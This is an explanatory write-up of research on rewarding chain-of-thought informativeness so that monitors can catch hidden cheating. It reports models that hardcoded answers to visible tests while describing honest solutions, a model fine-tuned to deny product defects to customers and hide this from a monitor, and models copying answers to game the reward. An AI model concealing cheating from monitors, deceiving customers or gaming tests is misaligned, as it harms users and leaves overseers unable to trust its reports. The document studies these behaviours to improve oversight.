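Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on a model whose thoughts had lost information under a length penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to think briefly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A judge model rated how complete and how readable the thoughts were, and they combined the two ratings into one score out of 4.

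| GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA | Median tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 881 | 3.79 |
| After compression | 261 | 3.48 |
| After the repair stage | 384 | 3.66 |

The repair stage regained 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, which neither stage of training had used, it regained 42.4% and kept 82.2%. On AIME problems, it regained 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Compression had also cut accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the repair raised it to 64.2%.

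This result is the least distinctive. The original loss was small, about a third of a point, and a reward for longer thoughts did about as well as the mutual-information reward. The score also includes the same kind of completeness rating that had risen while a monitor's accuracy fell. However, two other judge models agreed that the thoughts had improved.

### Repairing thoughts that hide cheating

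The coding experiment is a better test because hidden tests establish whether a program cheats. The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained against a monitor. The model usually wrote programs that passed only the visible tests, while describing a proper solution in its thoughts. The table compares several kinds of further training. A program counts as cheating if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, and false alarms are reported as a share of the programs that do not cheat.

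| Training | Cheating | Correct | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No cap on the best thoughts | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No chi-squared limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Longer thoughts do not explain the gain, since thoughts in the length control were almost exactly as long as in the full method. The last two versions detected more cheating but raised far more false alarms and wrote fewer correct programs. Without the chi-squared limit, the model cheated least, but most of its programs failed.

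Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than six in ten of the programs that cheated. In one case, the model planned in its thoughts to use Python's built-in `min` function to find the smallest number in a list. This gave the monitor no evidence that the program would instead return stored answers for the two lists in the visible tests.

In a further experiment, a model learned concealment from documents alone. Following a method from Haskins and colleagues, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents until it denied known product defects to customers. More documents, which described a monitor, then made its thoughts less revealing. After the repair stage, the model denied defects in 24.5% of the cases that had one, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. These averages come from two runs, which differed a lot in how often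 the model still denied defects.

### Revelation and replacement

A model whose thoughts hide its cheating can become more predictable in two ways. It can keep cheating and write thoughts that expose the plan, which the paper calls revelation. Or it can write different thoughts that lead to different behaviour, which it calls replacement.

On a task to convert degrees to radians, the starting model's thoughts gave the right formula, but its program returned stored answers for the two visible test values, 90 and 60. One retrained model wrote a similar program, but its thoughts included its plan to check for 90 and 60, and the monitor flagged it. Another retrained model described the general method and used it.

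In the coding experiment as a whole, replacement had the larger effect. Undetected cheating fell from 85% of all responses to 17%, and the drop in cheating alone would have brought it down to 26%. The monitor also got better at detection. It caught 37.8% of the cheating on problems where the starting model had cheated too, so the higher detection rate did not come from a shift to easier cases.

The team then swapped thoughts between models to find out what had changed. When the starting model wrote programs from its own thoughts, 12.0% were correct. When it used the retrained models' thoughts, 47.6% were correct, close to the retrained models' own 48.2%. The starting model could therefore already turn good thoughts into good programs, and the repair stage mainly taught it to write such thoughts. This also suggests that the chi-squared limit worked as intended, since the thoughts still led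 to much the same code.

Replacement is welcome when it turns cheating into honest work, but the reward does not favour honest work. A model that always announced its cheating could score as well as one that always announced honest work, as long as both models' outputs varied. The direction of change depends on the starting model's habits. Here, training against a monitor had made open cheating rare, so honest work was probably the easier way to become predictable. A model with different habits might move towards open cheating instead.

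A developer could limit replacement by constraining the overall mix of outputs instead of the outputs that follow each thought. The model would then have to keep its behaviour roughly the same and reveal more about it. But the overall mix is hard to compute because it is an average over every thought the model might write. The constraint would also allow a private code, since the meanings of individual thoughts could change as long as the changes cancelled out in the overall mix.

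### Models with nothing to repair

The method also helped a model that nobody had trained to conceal anything. The team applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and tested the model with harmful requests. A monitor read part of the thoughts and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers so that guessing scores 50%, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set of requests and by about 5 points on each of two others. The thoughts became slightly shorter. Unsafe answers became less common on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third (21.9% before, 22.8% after).

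Much of the gain came from removing misleading plans. On the first set, the starting model often planned to help with a harmful request and then refused. Among partial thoughts that led to a safe answer, the share with a plan to comply fell from 68.8% to 23.6%, so the monitor raised fewer false alarms.

This is closer to tidying up the thoughts than to making the model depend on them. Yu and colleagues measure causal importance by cutting the thoughts short, and doing so affected the safety of the answers no more than before. In the coding experiment, cutting the thoughts short had six times as much effect, and the share of programs that matched the plan in the thoughts rose from 7% to 79%.

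### How a model could game the reward

The simplest way for a thought to make the output predictable is to state it in advance. On GPQA questions, thoughts containing only the final answer received a reward of 0.103 per output token, while the retrained model's full reasoning received 0.100. The reward therefore does almost nothing to favor reasoning over a bare answer, so the model keeps reasoning mostly because of its existing tendency to reason.

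About a third of the thoughts in the coding experiment contained text that reappeared in the program. Deleting this copied text lowered detection only slightly, from 37.4% to 35.6%. The monitor caught 27.3% of the cheating responses that contained no copying, still far more than the original 1.4%.

A model that knows about the reward may copy the answer into its thoughts more often. In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt that explained the mutual-information reward and how to exploit it. Under that prompt, 26.0% of its thoughts included the answer at least twice, compared with 2.0% when the same prompt was used with an ordinary task reward. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses, and the researchers conclude that current models do not generally game the reward. The increase in copying suggests that models do respond to the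 reward, whether or not they write down a plan to exploit it. The thoughts still contained readable reasoning, so the copying did little harm in this case.

### What informative thoughts can leave out

High mutual information does not guarantee that thoughts reveal what a monitor needs to detect. If $Y$ is a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, then the total information is the sum of $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, which is what the thoughts reveal about that property, and $I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$, which is what they reveal about the rest of the output.

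Only the first part helps to detect cheating. Thoughts that specify every variable name and comment in a program would reveal a lot about the program, but all of that information could fall in the second part. The earlier paper proves that reading the thoughts can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I(Y;Z\mid X)}$. If the first part is 0.02, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points, however large the total is.

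Thoughts can also predict an output without giving the reason for it. Suppose the model that approves or denies loans by nationality cites a low income in its thoughts before every denial and a steady job before every approval. The thoughts predict the decision perfectly and earn a high reward, but they never mention nationality, the actual cause. They would be unfaithful under the definition in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which requires the information that determines the answer to pass from the prompt through the thoughts, because nationality bypasses them.

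A monitor can go wrong even when the thoughts are faithful. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that reason their way to a conclusion they already favour. Their thoughts may accurately reflect that distorted reasoning and still persuade a monitor that the response is safe. Mutual information would not help, since a persuasive justification predicts the response just as well as a frank one.

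The mutual-information reward is therefore most useful against thoughts that omit or contradict what the model does next. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist under further training or in a model that tries to evade monitoring. One run of their equation-solving test had developed unreadable thoughts, and they did not repeat that test with the chi-squared limit in place.
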